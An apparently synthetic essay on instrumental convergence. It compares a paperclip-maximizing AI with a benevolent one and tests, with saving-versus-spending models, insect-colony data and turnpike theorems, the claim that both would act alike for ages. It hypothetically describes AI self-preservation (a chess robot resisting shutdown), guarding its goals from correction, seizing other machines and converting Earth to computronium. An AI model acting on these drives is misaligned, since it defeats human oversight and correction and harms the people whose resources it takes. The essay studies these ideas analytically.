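# Why agents with different final goals behave alike until they spend their resources

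## The argument and its three possible conclusions

Philosophers and researchers who study the long-term effects of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare two imaginary agents, both far more capable than any human. One wants the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible, and the other wants it to contain as many flourishing lives as possible. According to one argument, each agent would do best by first gathering energy, matter, computing power and security, so the two would behave alike for a very long time, perhaps for millions of years. They would start to behave differently only when they began to use up what they had gathered.

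Early in its first million years, the paperclip maker makes hardly any paperclips. It improves its own software, because a better planner will make more paperclips later, and it studies physics and engineering for the same reason. It guards itself against breakdown and attack, because it can't make paperclips if it is wrecked. Then it builds machines to collect sunlight and uses the energy to launch von Neumann probes, spacecraft that spread from star to star and build copies of themselves from whatever material they find. The benefactor has the same reasons for each of these steps. To fill galaxies with happy people, it needs the galaxies, and it needs good engineering and protection against accidents as much as the paperclip maker does.

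### Final goals and the goals that serve them

A final goal (also called a terminal goal or terminal value) is what an agent wants for its own sake, such as paperclips or flourishing lives. An instrumental goal is what an agent wants only because it helps towards a final goal, such as sunlight or a working probe. Both imaginary agents are far-sighted maximizers, meaning that each wants as much as possible of something and values late results nearly as much as early ones. In the argument, such an agent's career has two phases. During the accumulation phase, it puts nearly all its resources into getting more resources, knowledge and security. During the spending phase, it turns those resources into what it wants for its own sake.

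The comparison rests on two theses, and Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave both their usual wording. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so on his account a superb planner could want only to count the grains of sand on one beach. The thesis is about which agents are possible, not how easy they would be to build.

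*Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the online AI safety reference Arbital, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, at least one possible agent design is a capable paperclip maximizer. In the strong form, such an agent also needs no special twist in its thinking and is no less competent because of its odd goal. The entry supports the strong form with a thought experiment. If aliens offered people a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake faces the same engineering problem. The comparison between the paperclip maximizer and the benefactor depends on the strong form, because if wanting paperclips made an agent a worse engineer, it would fall behind the benefactor from the start and the two would not behave alike.

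Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different final goals share certain instrumental goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it before Bostrom named it. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008) described tendencies that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used the example of a robot that cares only about winning chess games, though he told his audience that he did not care what the goal was. The robot has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off, since it would win no games afterwards, and a reason to take over other machines, since more computing power would improve its chess.

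His list and Bostrom's overlap heavily. The table sets Bostrom's five shared goals beside their nearest counterparts in Omohundro.

| Bostrom | Omohundro | Why it serves both agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Self-protection | An agent that still exists later can keep working towards its goal |
| Goal-content integrity | Making the goal explicit; protecting it, and the measurement of success, from tampering | A later self with another goal would work for something else |
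| Cognitive enhancement | Modelling and improving itself; approximating rational economic behaviour | Better decisions bring more of whatever the agent wants |
| Technological perfection | Efficient use of resources | The same inputs yield more |
| Resource acquisition | Acquiring space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) | Nearly every project needs them |

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom avoided the word because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that people file their tax returns, but nobody supposes they have a drive to do it. What follows relies mostly on the last row. The case for it is that most goals require physical and computational resources, as Omohundro wrote in a later paper, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013).

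This establishes only a limited likeness between agents. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives a semi-formal definition that divides all the policies an agent could follow into those that do some thing X (say, "gather more matter and energy") and those that do not. X is convergent if, for the great majority of goals that can be described compactly, the best policy does X. The best policy for making paperclips and the best policy for making diamonds can both do X and still differ in many details. Bostrom likewise warned that shared instrumental reasons do not make an agent's specific actions easy to predict.

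Instrumental convergence also does not specify when agents spend their resources. An agent that gathered a little iron in the morning and made paperclips from it in the afternoon would still fit the thesis. Concluding that agents with shared instrumental goals would behave alike for a million years requires a further claim about how long a patient agent delays spending.

### Land, his opponents and Taylor

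The British philosopher Nick Land made that further claim while attacking the orthogonality thesis on his blog *Xenosystems*. In a post that Pollack quotes at length in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land observed that even his opponents accept Omohundro's drives. He then claimed that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes" and that final goals are means that have become ends. Defenders of orthogonality answer that a paperclip maximizer can see as well as anyone that science is useful, so it loses nothing by not valuing science for its own sake. Arbital argues that it would also decline to rewrite its own goal, because doing so would result in fewer paperclips.

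*Book review* (jessicata, 2024), a review of a book that collects Land's posts, contains the clearest statement of the argument about timing. jessicata is the pen name of Jessica Taylor, who had earlier worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that studies how to make advanced AI safe. She wrote that coherent long-term preferences "converge to reasonably similar short-term preferences", which she identified with Omohundro's drives. She compared a paperclip maximizer with a friendly AI, meaning one whose values extend human values. In her account, both would want to turn most of the Earth into computronium (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible), convert living things into simulations or tiny machines, speed up the harvesting of the Sun's energy, and soon send von Neumann probes across the galaxy. The fate of the Earth is the most contestable item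 on that list. The two agents would disagree only about "luxury consumerism happening in the distant future", which she thought would probably become relevant only after millions of years. The probes would then build either a roughly human utopia or enormous structures of paperclips.

"Luxury consumerism" is a joking term with a serious use. Economists call a use of resources consumption when it serves someone's wants instead of producing more resources, so a galaxy of happy people and a galaxy of paperclips are both consumption, even if one is much better than the other. The term describes when the agent spends resources on these things, not how much they are worth.

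In Taylor's view, Land is right about most of what observers would see such agents do for a very long time, and his opponents are right that those actions can serve a distinct final goal. She rejected the word "orthogonal" because she thought preferences become more coherent as intelligence grows, so the two do not vary quite independently. But she saw no good reason to doubt that something close to a paperclip maximizer is possible in theory. She also wrote that a committed follower of Land and a committed advocate of fast progress towards friendly AI would agree about much of the next million years or so.

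All of this takes up a few sentences in a long review mostly about other things. Taylor asserted the convergence and the figure of millions of years without deriving either, so anyone testing the argument has to supply the steps.

### Five premises

Written out, the argument rests on five premises about each agent.

1. The agent is patient. Its discount rate, the rate per year at which it gives less weight to later results (including the yearly risk of losing everything), is very low.
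2. Its final goal takes unlimited resources. No stock is so large that the agent has no use for more.
3. The agent can reinvest its resources, so that what it holds now will bring it a larger stock later.
4. It can later turn that stock to any goal, to paperclips as readily as to lives.
5. Its final goal stays fixed in the meantime.

A toy calculation shows how the premises fit together. Suppose, for illustration, that reinvested resources double every century. If the agent puts a tonne of metal into mining machinery today instead of making paperclips, it will have 1,024 tonnes after a thousand years. If it cares about a paperclip made then nearly as much as about one made today, it does far better by reinvesting first. The same is true of the benefactor, which gives up about a thousand later happy lives for each early one, assuming that the thousandth life is worth about as much to it as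 the first (the second premise).

The first three premises therefore explain why each agent waits. In Arbital's more precise version of the second, an agent has a use for every joule of energy within reach if, for any plan it might follow, there is a better plan that uses one joule more. This shows that the agent wants the joule, but not that it wants to save it. The reinvestment premise is needed to show that, and it applies to knowledge as well as to metal. Arbital gives the example of research into technology, which is better done early because each invention can then be put to more uses.

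The fourth premise explains why the two agents wait in the same way. If making paperclips required storing iron and creating flourishing lives required storing carbon, both agents would save, but they would visibly save different things. Bostrom thought that mature technology would remove most of this difference, since it could process space, time, matter and free energy to serve almost any goal. The agents' similarity during the accumulation phase depends heavily on this claim, which is as much about future engineering as about goals.

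Only the fifth premise gives us reason to expect that the paperclip maker, after its long wait, will ever make paperclips. This premise also separates the argument from Land's view. A far-sighted maximizer still treats resources as a means, however long it spends collecting them. Arbital makes the point from the designer's perspective, noting that a paperclip maximizer that also valued resources for themselves might keep them instead of spending them.

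All five premises describe an agent without serious rivals, as does Bostrom's account of unlimited expansion. He thought that when several agents of similar power compete, strategic considerations complicate their instrumental reasons in ways that nobody yet fully understands.

### Three conclusions

People can draw at least three conclusions from the argument, each stronger than the one before, and the five premises support them to different degrees:

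1. The two agents act alike for a long time.
2. Nobody can tell their final goals apart during that time.
3. Their final goals do not matter.

The three conclusions are easy to confuse. The first is that the agents act alike in most of what they do. It holds if each agent puts 99.9% of its resources into the same kinds of projects, whatever happens to the remaining 0.1%. The premises bear directly on this conclusion because they concern where a patient agent gets the best return.

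The second conclusion, which concerns evidence, requires an added premise about what observers can see and what they already know. In an example from Arbital, an explorer lands on a distant planet and finds a vast structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. She can infer that some intelligence built it, because efficient transport of material and energy helps with almost any large project, but she cannot infer whether the builders wanted cars or computers. A visitor might be equally unable to tell what two accumulating agents wanted. But the 0.1% matters a great deal here, because a single revealing exception is enough to identify a goal. An observer may also have information other than the agent's conduct. Bostrom pointed out that one can sometimes predict what an agent will pursue from what its designers managed to build into it, or from the human mind on which they modelled it.

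The third conclusion is a judgement of value, so it doesn't follow from similar behaviour without a premise about what is worth caring about. Someone might hold, for instance, that events millions of years away count for nothing, or that only conduct matters and what an agent wants is its own affair. Neither view is among the five premises, and Arbital says outright that claims about instrumental convergence are not ethical claims. Taylor's own statement of the argument doesn't contain the third conclusion either, and in it one agent still ends with a utopia and the other with a heap of paperclips.

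## When a patient agent saves and when it spends

How long the paperclip maker and the benefactor act alike depends on when each stops gathering resources and starts spending them. A model with only one kind of machine gives a rule for when an agent switches and shows which facts about the agent affect the timing.

### Machines that build machines

Suppose an agent starts with one machine, and nothing it makes after year T counts. In a year, a machine can build g new machines, make k units of the final good, or divide its time between the two. The agent wants as many units as possible by year T and doesn't care how early it gets them. Only k depends on the agent's final goal. It might be a billion paperclips for the paperclip maker or three years of happy life for the benefactor.

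Take a machine with s years left before the end. If it works on goods, it makes them at a rate of k units a year. If it builds machines instead, it makes g of them a year, and each can then turn out k units a year for the s years that remain. So building is better when

g × k × s > k

Both sides contain k, so it cancels, which leaves s > 1/g. The agent should build nothing but machines until 1/g years before the end, and then make nothing but goods. (Before that date a new machine could do better still by building more machines, so the comparison understates the case for building early.)

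If the stock of machines can grow by 10% a year (g = 0.1), the agent switches from saving to spending 10 years before the end. The table shows what a 100-year plan yields for different switching dates, assuming continuous growth.

| Years of making goods at the end | Machines at the switch | Total output, in multiples of k |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (no building at all) | 1 | 100 |
| 20 | 2,981 | 59,600 |
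| 10 | 8,103 | 81,000 |
| 5 | 13,360 | 66,800 |
| 1 | 19,930 | 19,900 |

An agent that starts producing goods immediately ends up with about one eight-hundredth of what it could have had. Near the end, starting a few years too early or too late reduces the total by much less, but the best date is the same whether the agent's goal is paperclips or lives.

The date of the switch still doesn't depend on k if the agent discounts later goods or if machines wear out. In both cases a new machine is worth a little less, so the agent switches a little earlier. A discount rate of 0.1% a year makes the switch about 18 days earlier. If 2% of machines break down each year, the final phase lasts 11.2 years instead of 10. The date would depend on k if k changed over time. If the technique for making happy lives improved by 5% a year while the technique for making paperclips stayed the same, the benefactor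 would switch 8.1 years before the end, roughly two years later than the paperclip maker. So the goal can affect the date of the switch, though in this example the two agents behave differently only in the last decade.

The final phase has a fixed length, so it takes up a smaller share of a longer plan. The shared phase takes up 90% of a 100-year plan and 99.999% of a million-year plan. The second figure follows from the model's arithmetic but is physically unrealistic, because after growing 10% a year for that long, the number of machines would have more than 43,000 digits. If physical limits stopped the growth after 10,000 years, the agent would spend the other 990,000 making goods. The model therefore supports only the claim that the agents act alike while growth lasts.

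Two of its assumptions do most of the work. Output is proportional to the number of machines, so there is never a reason to do a bit of both. And there is a deadline, which both agents share. (The restriction to one kind of machine matters less, since turnpike theorems in economics extend the pattern to many kinds of capital.)

The abrupt switch also depends on the agent being able to make goods equally well at any time. Kosowsky (2024), in *Reinterpreting Delay and Procrastination*, studies an agent with a fixed deadline whose chances to spend arrive at random and vary in quality. The agent doesn't prefer early results to late ones. It is choosy at first and becomes less so as the deadline approaches. Near the end, it spends its whole stock on any chance above a minimum quality, which falls to zero at the deadline. The agent can't reinvest, so the model doesn't test the switching rule, but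 it suggests that a real agent might shift gradually from saving to spending.

### Insect colonies

Biologists reached the same rule by studying wasps and bees. In many species the colony lasts a single season. A mated queen founds it in spring, and her first offspring are workers, which gather food and help raise more young. Later she produces males and new queens, which biologists call sexuals. Only the sexuals can produce next year's colonies, so they correspond to the final good. Workers correspond to machines, and the end of the season corresponds to year T.

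In *Modeling social insect populations II*, Macevicz and Oster (1976) found that a colony leaves the most sexuals if it raises only workers at first, then switches to raising only sexuals. Biologists call this a "bang-bang" schedule. A later paper, *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects*, recasts the model in one-day steps. The founding queen counts as a single worker, the colony's daily output is proportional to its number of workers, and each insect has a fixed chance of surviving to the next day, so the model is the same as the machine model with breakdowns.

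Colonies of many annual wasps, bumblebees and sweat bees grow in two distinct phases, and recent work on bumblebees still starts from that pattern. *Gyne production is regulated by the brood in a social bee* describes an abrupt shift from workers to sexuals, but adds that the trigger remains mostly unknown. Other species fit the pattern badly because their colonies raise workers and sexuals at the same time. This mixed production is the best schedule when output isn't proportional to colony size, for example when the thousandth worker adds less than the tenth. It was usually explained as a hedge against an early end to the season, but that explanation now looks weaker. According to *Sex‐allocation conflict and sexual selection throughout the lifespan of eusocial colonies*, earlier models had shown that a varying environment is not enough by itself to make mixed production the best schedule.

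The same paper also models a conflict between agents with different goals. Queens and workers are related to the young in different degrees, so natural selection pulls them towards different proportions of males and new queens. In the model, this conflict over the final product changes only the date of the switch, not the shape of the growth curve.

The insects give the rule moderate support. The two-phase shape is common where the rule's assumptions roughly hold, and theory can be used to identify which assumption fails when colonies mix the two phases. It is much less clear that real colonies switch on the date a model predicts. Annual colonies also provide no evidence about patience over long periods, because their season lasts only a few months. Colonies of honeybees and many ants live for years, but they alternate between raising workers and raising sexuals instead of saving everything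 for one final burst.

### When each further unit adds less

The agent in the machine model values the millionth paperclip as much as the first. But many goals have diminishing returns, so each further unit of resources adds less than the one before. An agent with such a goal has a reason to spread its spending over time, because a huge burst at the end would go mostly to units it hardly values.

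Economists describe the strength of diminishing returns with a single number, here written e. When the agent doubles its spending in a year, the value of one more unit falls by a factor of 2 to the power e. With e = 0 it doesn't fall at all. With e = 1 it halves, and with e = 2 it drops to a quarter. Now suppose that the agent's wealth earns a return r each year, that its discount rate is d, and that it can turn wealth into the final good whenever it likes. (The last assumption makes this agent more flexible than the machine builder, which could not melt down its machines for paperclips.)

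The best plan follows in three steps. On such a plan, the agent can't gain by moving a unit of spending from one year to the next. A unit saved for a year grows by r and loses d in weight, so the value of one more unit of spending has to fall by r − d each year, or the agent would do better to shift some. Since that value falls by e per cent for every 1% rise in spending, spending must grow at (r − d)/e a year. Finally, if the agent spends a constant share of its wealth, then its wealth grows at the same rate as its spending, and that rate is r minus the share. Setting the two rates equal gives

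share of wealth spent per year = [d − (1 − e)r]/e

Like the switching rule, this formula doesn't depend on what the agent is making. If each unit of wealth bought twice as many paperclips, every plan would improve in the same proportion, so the best plan would stay the same. But the formula does depend on e, which is also a feature of the final goal. With r = 3% and d = 0.1%, it gives the following results.

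| e | Share of wealth spent each year | Share of yearly return spent | Growth of wealth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no best plan | – | – |
| 1 | 0.10% | 3% | 2.90% |
| 1.1 | 0.36% | 12% | 2.64% |
| 2 | 1.55% | 52% | 1.45% |
| 5 | 2.42% | 81% | 0.58% |

Two agents with the same patience, one with e = 1 and the other with e = 2, differ fifteenfold in their spending from the first year, so an observer with access to their accounts could soon tell them apart. The first agent initially spends less, but its wealth grows faster, and after about 190 years it spends more in absolute terms than the second. After a thousand years, the first has multiplied its wealth about 4 trillion times and the second about 2 million times.

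Extra patience does little to close the gap. Without discounting, the agent with e = 2 would still spend 1.5% of its wealth each year. It saves less because it expects to be very rich later, when spending another unit would add little value.

This is a problem for the argument as people usually state it. An agent with e = 2 has a use for every further joule, so it seems to meet the requirement that its goal take unlimited resources, yet it spends half of its return on the final good from the beginning. An agent accumulates nearly all of its return only if each further unit is worth almost as much as the one before, or at least if e is not much above 1. Agents with the same e still act alike, whether they want paperclips or lives.

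At the low end of the scale, the formula breaks down. With e = 0.5, it gives a spending rate of −2.8% of wealth per year, which is impossible. With these values of r and d, the formula fails whenever e is below about 0.97, including at e = 0, which describes the pure paperclip maximizer from which the argument began.

A deadline would remove the difficulty. The agent with e = 0.5 should spend 0.18% of its wealth in the first year if the deadline is 100 years away, and about two parts in a hundred trillion if it is 1,000 years away. The best first-year share approaches zero as the deadline moves further away. But with no deadline, never spending is the worst plan available, because the agent gets nothing.

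### The agent that never spends

The philosopher John Pollock illustrated the difficulty with a 1983 example, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013). Ordinary fine wine improves for some years and then goes off, but EverBetter Wine never stops improving. On any given day, its owner would do better to wait until tomorrow, but an owner who always waits never tastes the wine.

In *When Does Charity Do the Most Good?*, Buchanan (2016) put the same problem to a conference of lawyers and people who run large foundations. A new charity has $100 million. For $100 it can free one patient from the symptoms of an incurable disease for a year, and the price will never change. It can also invest at 3% a year after inflation. If it spends everything now, it helps a million people. If it waits a year, it helps 30,000 more, and if it waits just under fifty years, it helps 4 million. Buchanan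 assumed, as most people would on reflection, that a patient's suffering counts the same in either year. The charity then faces the same choice with four times the money, and by the same reasoning it should wait again.

Each step compares spending now with spending at a particular later date, and each comparison is correct. The mistake is to treat the steps together as a plan. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a man in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends one day in Hell. The trade is worth making, so he accepts. The next evening, before he can collect, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell. He accepts every such offer and spends eternity in Hell, while the number of days he is owed in Heaven keeps growing.

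The man could have avoided this by thinking about which later offers he would accept. Waiting a year is worth something only if the agent will spend later, so an agent that foresees it will always put off spending should spend today. But if it reasons this way every year, it can expect to spend next year, and then it does better to wait. An agent that expects to follow either policy, always waiting or spending at every chance, therefore has a reason to abandon it.

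If the whole 0.1% discount rate stands for the yearly chance of losing everything, an agent with e = 0 and a 3% return still keeps waiting, because the return outweighs the risk every year. Its chance of still having anything after 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000, and if it does, it continues to wait. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a gambling game with this structure, in which the player continues until it quits or loses. The prize grows so fast that an agent maximizing expected value never quits, so it always loses if the game ends in finite time.

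Economists ran into the problem while studying how much a nation should save. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a volume from the 1960s, Koopmans compared growth plans for an economy whose population increases without end. When he measured welfare per head, a best plan existed at a discount rate of zero but not at any lower rate. When he instead counted every person equally, giving larger generations more weight, a best plan existed only with a positive discount rate. Saving lets a later generation consume more, and the later that generation lives, the more people benefit. Koopmans took this as a sign that, when the future has no end, mathematics rules out some ethical principles a planner might otherwise adopt. The result is a particular problem for the benefactor, which wants as many flourishing lives as possible and therefore counts people rather than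 averages.

### Ways out and what they cost

Some members of Buchanan's audience changed the example. One, a lawyer who runs a foundation, said she would spend part of the money on testing whether the disease was really incurable and part on bringing the $100 price down. She also suggested partial grants that others would have to match. These are sensible ideas for a real foundation, but the charity would face the same puzzle as soon as the useful research ran out. Research into a cheaper treatment is an investment, and a good one gives the charity a further reason to hold back the rest of its money until the price has fallen.

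Discounting more steeply solves the problem, but it leaves the agent no longer far-sighted in any useful sense. With r = 3%, an agent with e = 0.5 needs a discount rate above 1.5% a year to have a best plan. At that rate, it gives a result a thousand years away about one three-millionth of the weight of a result today. Steeper discounting helps the agent with e = 0 even less, because no discount rate gives it a long accumulation phase followed by a spending phase. It never spends if it discounts at less than 3%, and it spends everything at once if it discounts at more than 3%.

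There is also a moral objection to discounting. Koopmans noted that the economists Frank Ramsey and Roy Harrod thought only equal weights for all generations were ethically defensible, and Buchanan rejects discounting for human lives on the same ground. We wouldn't expect a paperclip maximizer to care about this, but a benefactor might care a great deal. Even the strictest moralist, though, can discount for the risk that the future doesn't arrive. A discussant in the *Study week* volume argued that if time runs back without limit as well as forward, positive discount rates also fail in an economy that isn't growing, which leaves only a rate of zero. This matters little for an agent with a definite starting date.

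Another proposal is to require a ceiling on the value of outcomes. If the wine improves for ever but never gets past a score of 100, its owner can drink it at 99 and lose at most one point, even though there is still no best day to drink it. Arntzenius and colleagues make the same observation about a person whom God allows to choose any finite lifespan. "Pick a large number" is reasonable advice only if value has a ceiling, since otherwise any number falls infinitely short. They nonetheless regard a general ban on unlimited value as ad hoc, because preferences without a ceiling can be coherent. A ceiling also creates a problem for the comparison of the two accumulators, because an agent close to its ceiling has little left to gain from another galaxy and so has much less reason to accumulate on a vast scale.

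One can also redefine "best". Under the overtaking criterion, which economists devised for problems of this kind, one plan beats another if its running total moves ahead at some date and stays ahead. This allows comparisons between plans whose totals are both infinite. It still finds no best plan for Buchanan's charity, because spending in year 100 overtakes spending in year 50, and spending in year 150 overtakes both. The criterion can fail even in growth problems where further saving eventually stops being worthwhile. In *Non-Existence of Optimal Programs in Continuous Time*, Fabbri, Faggian and Freni (2016) constructed an undiscounted economy with a single ideal steady state in which no overtaking-best plan exists from any starting point near that state. An agent that is strictly neutral about timing may have to accept some limitation of this kind. Earlier work that Koopmans cites showed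 that no measure of value over all possible consumption paths can be neutral about timing and also satisfy certain other reasonable conditions.

The agent could also choose a date in advance and bind itself to it. It could build a vault that opens in a million years and a factory that then converts the contents into paperclips, whatever its later self would prefer. It still has no best date to choose, because a later one is always better. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that a perfectly rational agent should welcome the ability to bind itself, even if it never expects its values to change. They also hold that an agent without this ability may come to ruin even if it reasons perfectly. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this excuse has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that philosophers should reject it. On his view, a disaster counts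 against the rule that led to it, even if self-binding would have averted it.

The arbitrariness of the date is the larger problem for predicting behaviour. Of two paperclip maximizers with the same resources and patience, one could wait a thousand years before spending and the other a billion, and neither would have made an error. An observer couldn't tell from their goal which to expect. The law sometimes sets an arbitrary spending requirement, but an agent without rivals or overseers has no such law to obey. American foundations, for example, must pay out 5% of their principal each year, which stops them from hoarding everything, though Buchanan points out that large foundations can earn 10 to 20% and so keep growing anyway.

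In later work, Pollock responded by giving up the search for the best plan. He argued in *Against Optimality* that outside toy problems there usually isn't one. A robot that compares two ways of delivering a document can always improve the worse one by adding another useful errand, such as recharging its battery, and this can go on indefinitely. He proposed that an agent combine all the plans it has adopted into a master plan, and adopt a new plan if doing so raises the expected value of the whole. In *Plans And Decisions* (2005), he described decision-making on this view as a process that never terminates. The proposal lets the owner of EverBetter Wine adopt a plan, since "drink it in ten years" is better than no plan. But before the ten years are up, the owner will see that "drink it in twenty" is better still and revise the plan. Because the wine always improves, the owner will keep postponing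 the date and never open the bottle.

The remaining solution is for growth itself to slow down. In the machine model without a deadline, an agent with a small positive discount rate builds machines until their growth rate falls to the discount rate, then starts making goods. With d = 0.1%, that happens when a machine needs a thousand years to build another like itself. The term k cancels here as well. This solution requires only that the agent be slightly impatient or face a slight risk of losing everything, and it preserves both the long accumulation phase and the similarity between the two agents. However, the length of the phase then depends not only on the agents' goals and patience but also on how long their resources can physically keep growing.

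## Why best paths to different end points share a long middle

In 1958 the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow compared economic growth to a car journey that can use a turnpike, a fast American toll road. On a short trip between two villages, a driver may do best to stay on the back roads. On a long trip, the driver does best to take the turnpike, even if reaching it means a detour, and to leave it only near the destination. Two drivers who leave the same village for different places at the far end of the country will therefore share most of the route.

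Turnpike theorems state this comparison mathematically, and they are the strongest formal support for the claim that the paperclip maker and the benefactor would act alike. The machine model had a single good, so it could show only when an agent stops saving. Turnpike theorems also show which goods an agent saves when there are many to choose from.

### The fastest-growing mix

In these theorems, the turnpike is a mix of goods. It comes from a model that the mathematician John von Neumann published in 1937, in which an economy has many goods and many production processes. Each process turns fixed amounts of some goods into fixed amounts of others over one period. The model treats workers only as something the economy produces from food and housing. It has no scarce natural resources, and nobody consumes anything for its own sake. These assumptions are odd for a human society but fit an agent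 in its accumulation phase fairly well.

Von Neumann proved that such an economy has a highest rate at which all its stocks can grow together in constant proportions. He also found accompanying prices at which, if the interest rate equals the growth rate, every process in use breaks even and no process makes a profit. Samuelson (1970), in *What Makes for a Beautiful Problem in Science?*, asked whether one could explain turnpikes to a neighbour at a dinner party. He thought the first step was easy enough, because some set of proportions should grow fastest if every good helps to produce every other.

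Suppose an agent's factories need steel frames and glass mirrors. A year's output, including what remains of the old stock, is 2.2 × √(steel × glass) tonnes, and the agent can divide it between steel and glass as it likes. The table shows what happens to 100 tonnes.

| Steel : glass at the start | Total after a year (tonnes) | Shortfall from the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 110.0 | – |
| 60 : 40 | 107.8 | 2% |
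| 70 : 30 | 100.8 | 8% |
| 80 : 20 | 88.0 | 20% |
| 90 : 10 | 66.0 | 40% |

The paperclip maker and the benefactor each start with 90 tonnes of steel and 10 of glass, and each cares only about its stock after 100 years. The paperclip maker wants to end with nine tonnes of steel for every tonne of glass. The benefactor plans to house people under glass domes, so it wants the reverse.

The two agents' best plans are identical for 99 years. The first year yields 66 tonnes, which both agents split equally between steel and glass. They keep the mix equal while the stock grows by 10% a year, until the last year, when each divides the output in the proportions it wants. Each ends with about 827,000 tonnes.

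The paperclip maker started with exactly the mix it wanted to end with, but gave it up in the first year. If it had kept to 90:10, its stock would have shrunk by a third every year and weighed less than a billionth of a gram at the end. Even keeping a 60:40 mix in favour of steel after the first year would have left it with only about 13% of what it could have had.

### Radner's theorem and its proof

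Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow's proof for two goods was not quite complete and covered only paths close to the turnpike. Radner (1961), in *Prices and the Turnpike*, proved a general theorem about agents that judge a plan only by its final stocks. For any tolerance around the fastest-growing mix, there is a number N such that no best plan spends more than N periods outside that tolerance. N depends on the tolerance, the starting stocks and what the agent wants at the end, but not on the length of the plan.

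The proof compares the best plan with a crude one. In the steel and glass example, with a tolerance that runs from 20:80 to 80:20 and a plan of T years, it goes like this:

1. Measure every stock at von Neumann's prices. Here steel and glass have the same price, so value is simply weight. No plan can raise the value by more than 10% in any year.
2. A year that begins outside the tolerance falls at least 20% short of that. A plan with n such years therefore ends with at most 100 × 0.8ⁿ × 1.1ᵀ tonnes.
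3. The paperclip maker could always follow a crude plan. It could throw away 80 tonnes of steel on the first day, let the remaining 10 tonnes of each good grow at 10% a year, and ignore any glass it doesn't want at the end. That would give it 11.1 × 1.1ᵀ tonnes in the proportions it wants.
4. The best plan is at least as good as the crude one, so 100 × 0.8ⁿ must be at least 11.1. This allows at most nine years outside the tolerance.

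The term 1.1ᵀ appears on both sides and cancels, so the limit is nine years for a plan of any length. Narrowing the tolerance to mixes between 40:60 and 60:40 raises the limit to 107 years, because a year just outside that range loses only 2%. The best plan is well within both limits, with just one year that begins off the equal mix.

Radner's theorem limits how many periods the agent spends off the turnpike, but not when they occur, so in principle some could fall in the middle. For one class of economies, Panek proves a "very strong" version of the theorem, in which a best path that has reached the turnpike stays on it in every later period except perhaps the last.

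The fastest-growing mix depends only on technology, so it is the same for both agents. To rule out one agent hoarding iron and the other carbon, the argument relied on the assumption that each could later turn its stock to any goal. Radner's theorem requires only that an agent can make what it wants from the shared mix, and that the resources lost in doing so don't grow with the length of the plan. Such an agent has no reason to stock up on iron or carbon until near the end. This doesn't hold for goods that nobody can remake, which von Neumann's model leaves out. For example, an agent that wants today's forests to exist at the end has to keep them from the beginning.

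### Slower conversion

The two agents diverge only in the last year because they can divide their output freely. They would diverge earlier if production followed fixed recipes. Suppose making a tonne of steel takes 0.68 tonnes of steel and 0.23 tonnes of glass, and making a tonne of glass takes 0.68 tonnes of glass and 0.23 tonnes of steel. Equal stocks still grow by 10% a year. An agent can find its best plan by working backward from the stock it wants, calculating what it needs a year at a time. Each step back halves the stock's distance from an equal mix of steel and glass.

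| Years before the end | Steel share, paperclip maker | Steel share, benefactor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 55% | 45% |
| 5 | 51.25% | 48.75% |
| 10 | 50.04% | 49.96% |

Radner's proof doesn't cover this economy, because a 60:40 stock gains 10% in weight just as an equal one does, so there is no yearly loss to add up. In a later printing of the paper, *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal with Regard only to Final States* (1973), Radner says that one of his two most restrictive conditions is that only one direction of growth breaks even. The agents here still stay near the equal mix, because any lean towards steel doubles every year. A 60:40 stock reaches 90:10 two years later, and after that the agent has more steel than it can combine with its glass. McKenzie (1963), in *Turnpike Theorems for a Generalized Leontief Model*, extended Radner's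 result to economies of this type. He showed that best paths approach the set of all mixes that break even, and then studied how they move within it.

### Investors and risk

So far each agent has known exactly what its plan would yield, but another family of theorems deals with investors who face risk. Such an investor cares only about its wealth at a distant date, and until then divides its wealth between a safe asset and risky ones. In *Abstract, Classic, and Explicit Turnpikes*, Guasoni, Kardaras and colleagues (2011) trace these results to work by Jan Mossin in 1968 and credit Hayne Leland with introducing the name "portfolio turnpike" in 1972.

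An investor's attitude to risk depends on the number e, which measured diminishing returns in the rule for spending. Whenever e is above zero, a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. Economists call e "relative risk aversion" in this context. The next table shows two of its effects for investors whose e is the same at every level of wealth. The first is the minimum chance of success an investor needs to accept a gamble that will either double or halve its wealth. The second is the share of wealth it puts into a risky asset that returns 2% a year more than the safe one, with a standard deviation of 20%. The usual formula for that share divides the extra return by the product of e and the variance.

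| e | Chance of doubling needed | Share in the risky asset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | as much as it can borrow |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 25% |
| 5 | 94% | 10% |

Most investors don't have the same e at every level of wealth, but the theorems show that over a long horizon only its value at very high wealth matters. Huberman and Ross (1983), in *Portfolio Turnpike Theorems, Risk Aversion, and Regularly Varying Utility Functions*, proved that an investor's best policy approaches a fixed policy as the horizon lengthens if and only if the investor's relative risk aversion approaches a fixed value as wealth grows, though one direction of this result has important qualifications. Two investors end up with nearly the same portfolio only if their relative risk aversion approaches the same value.

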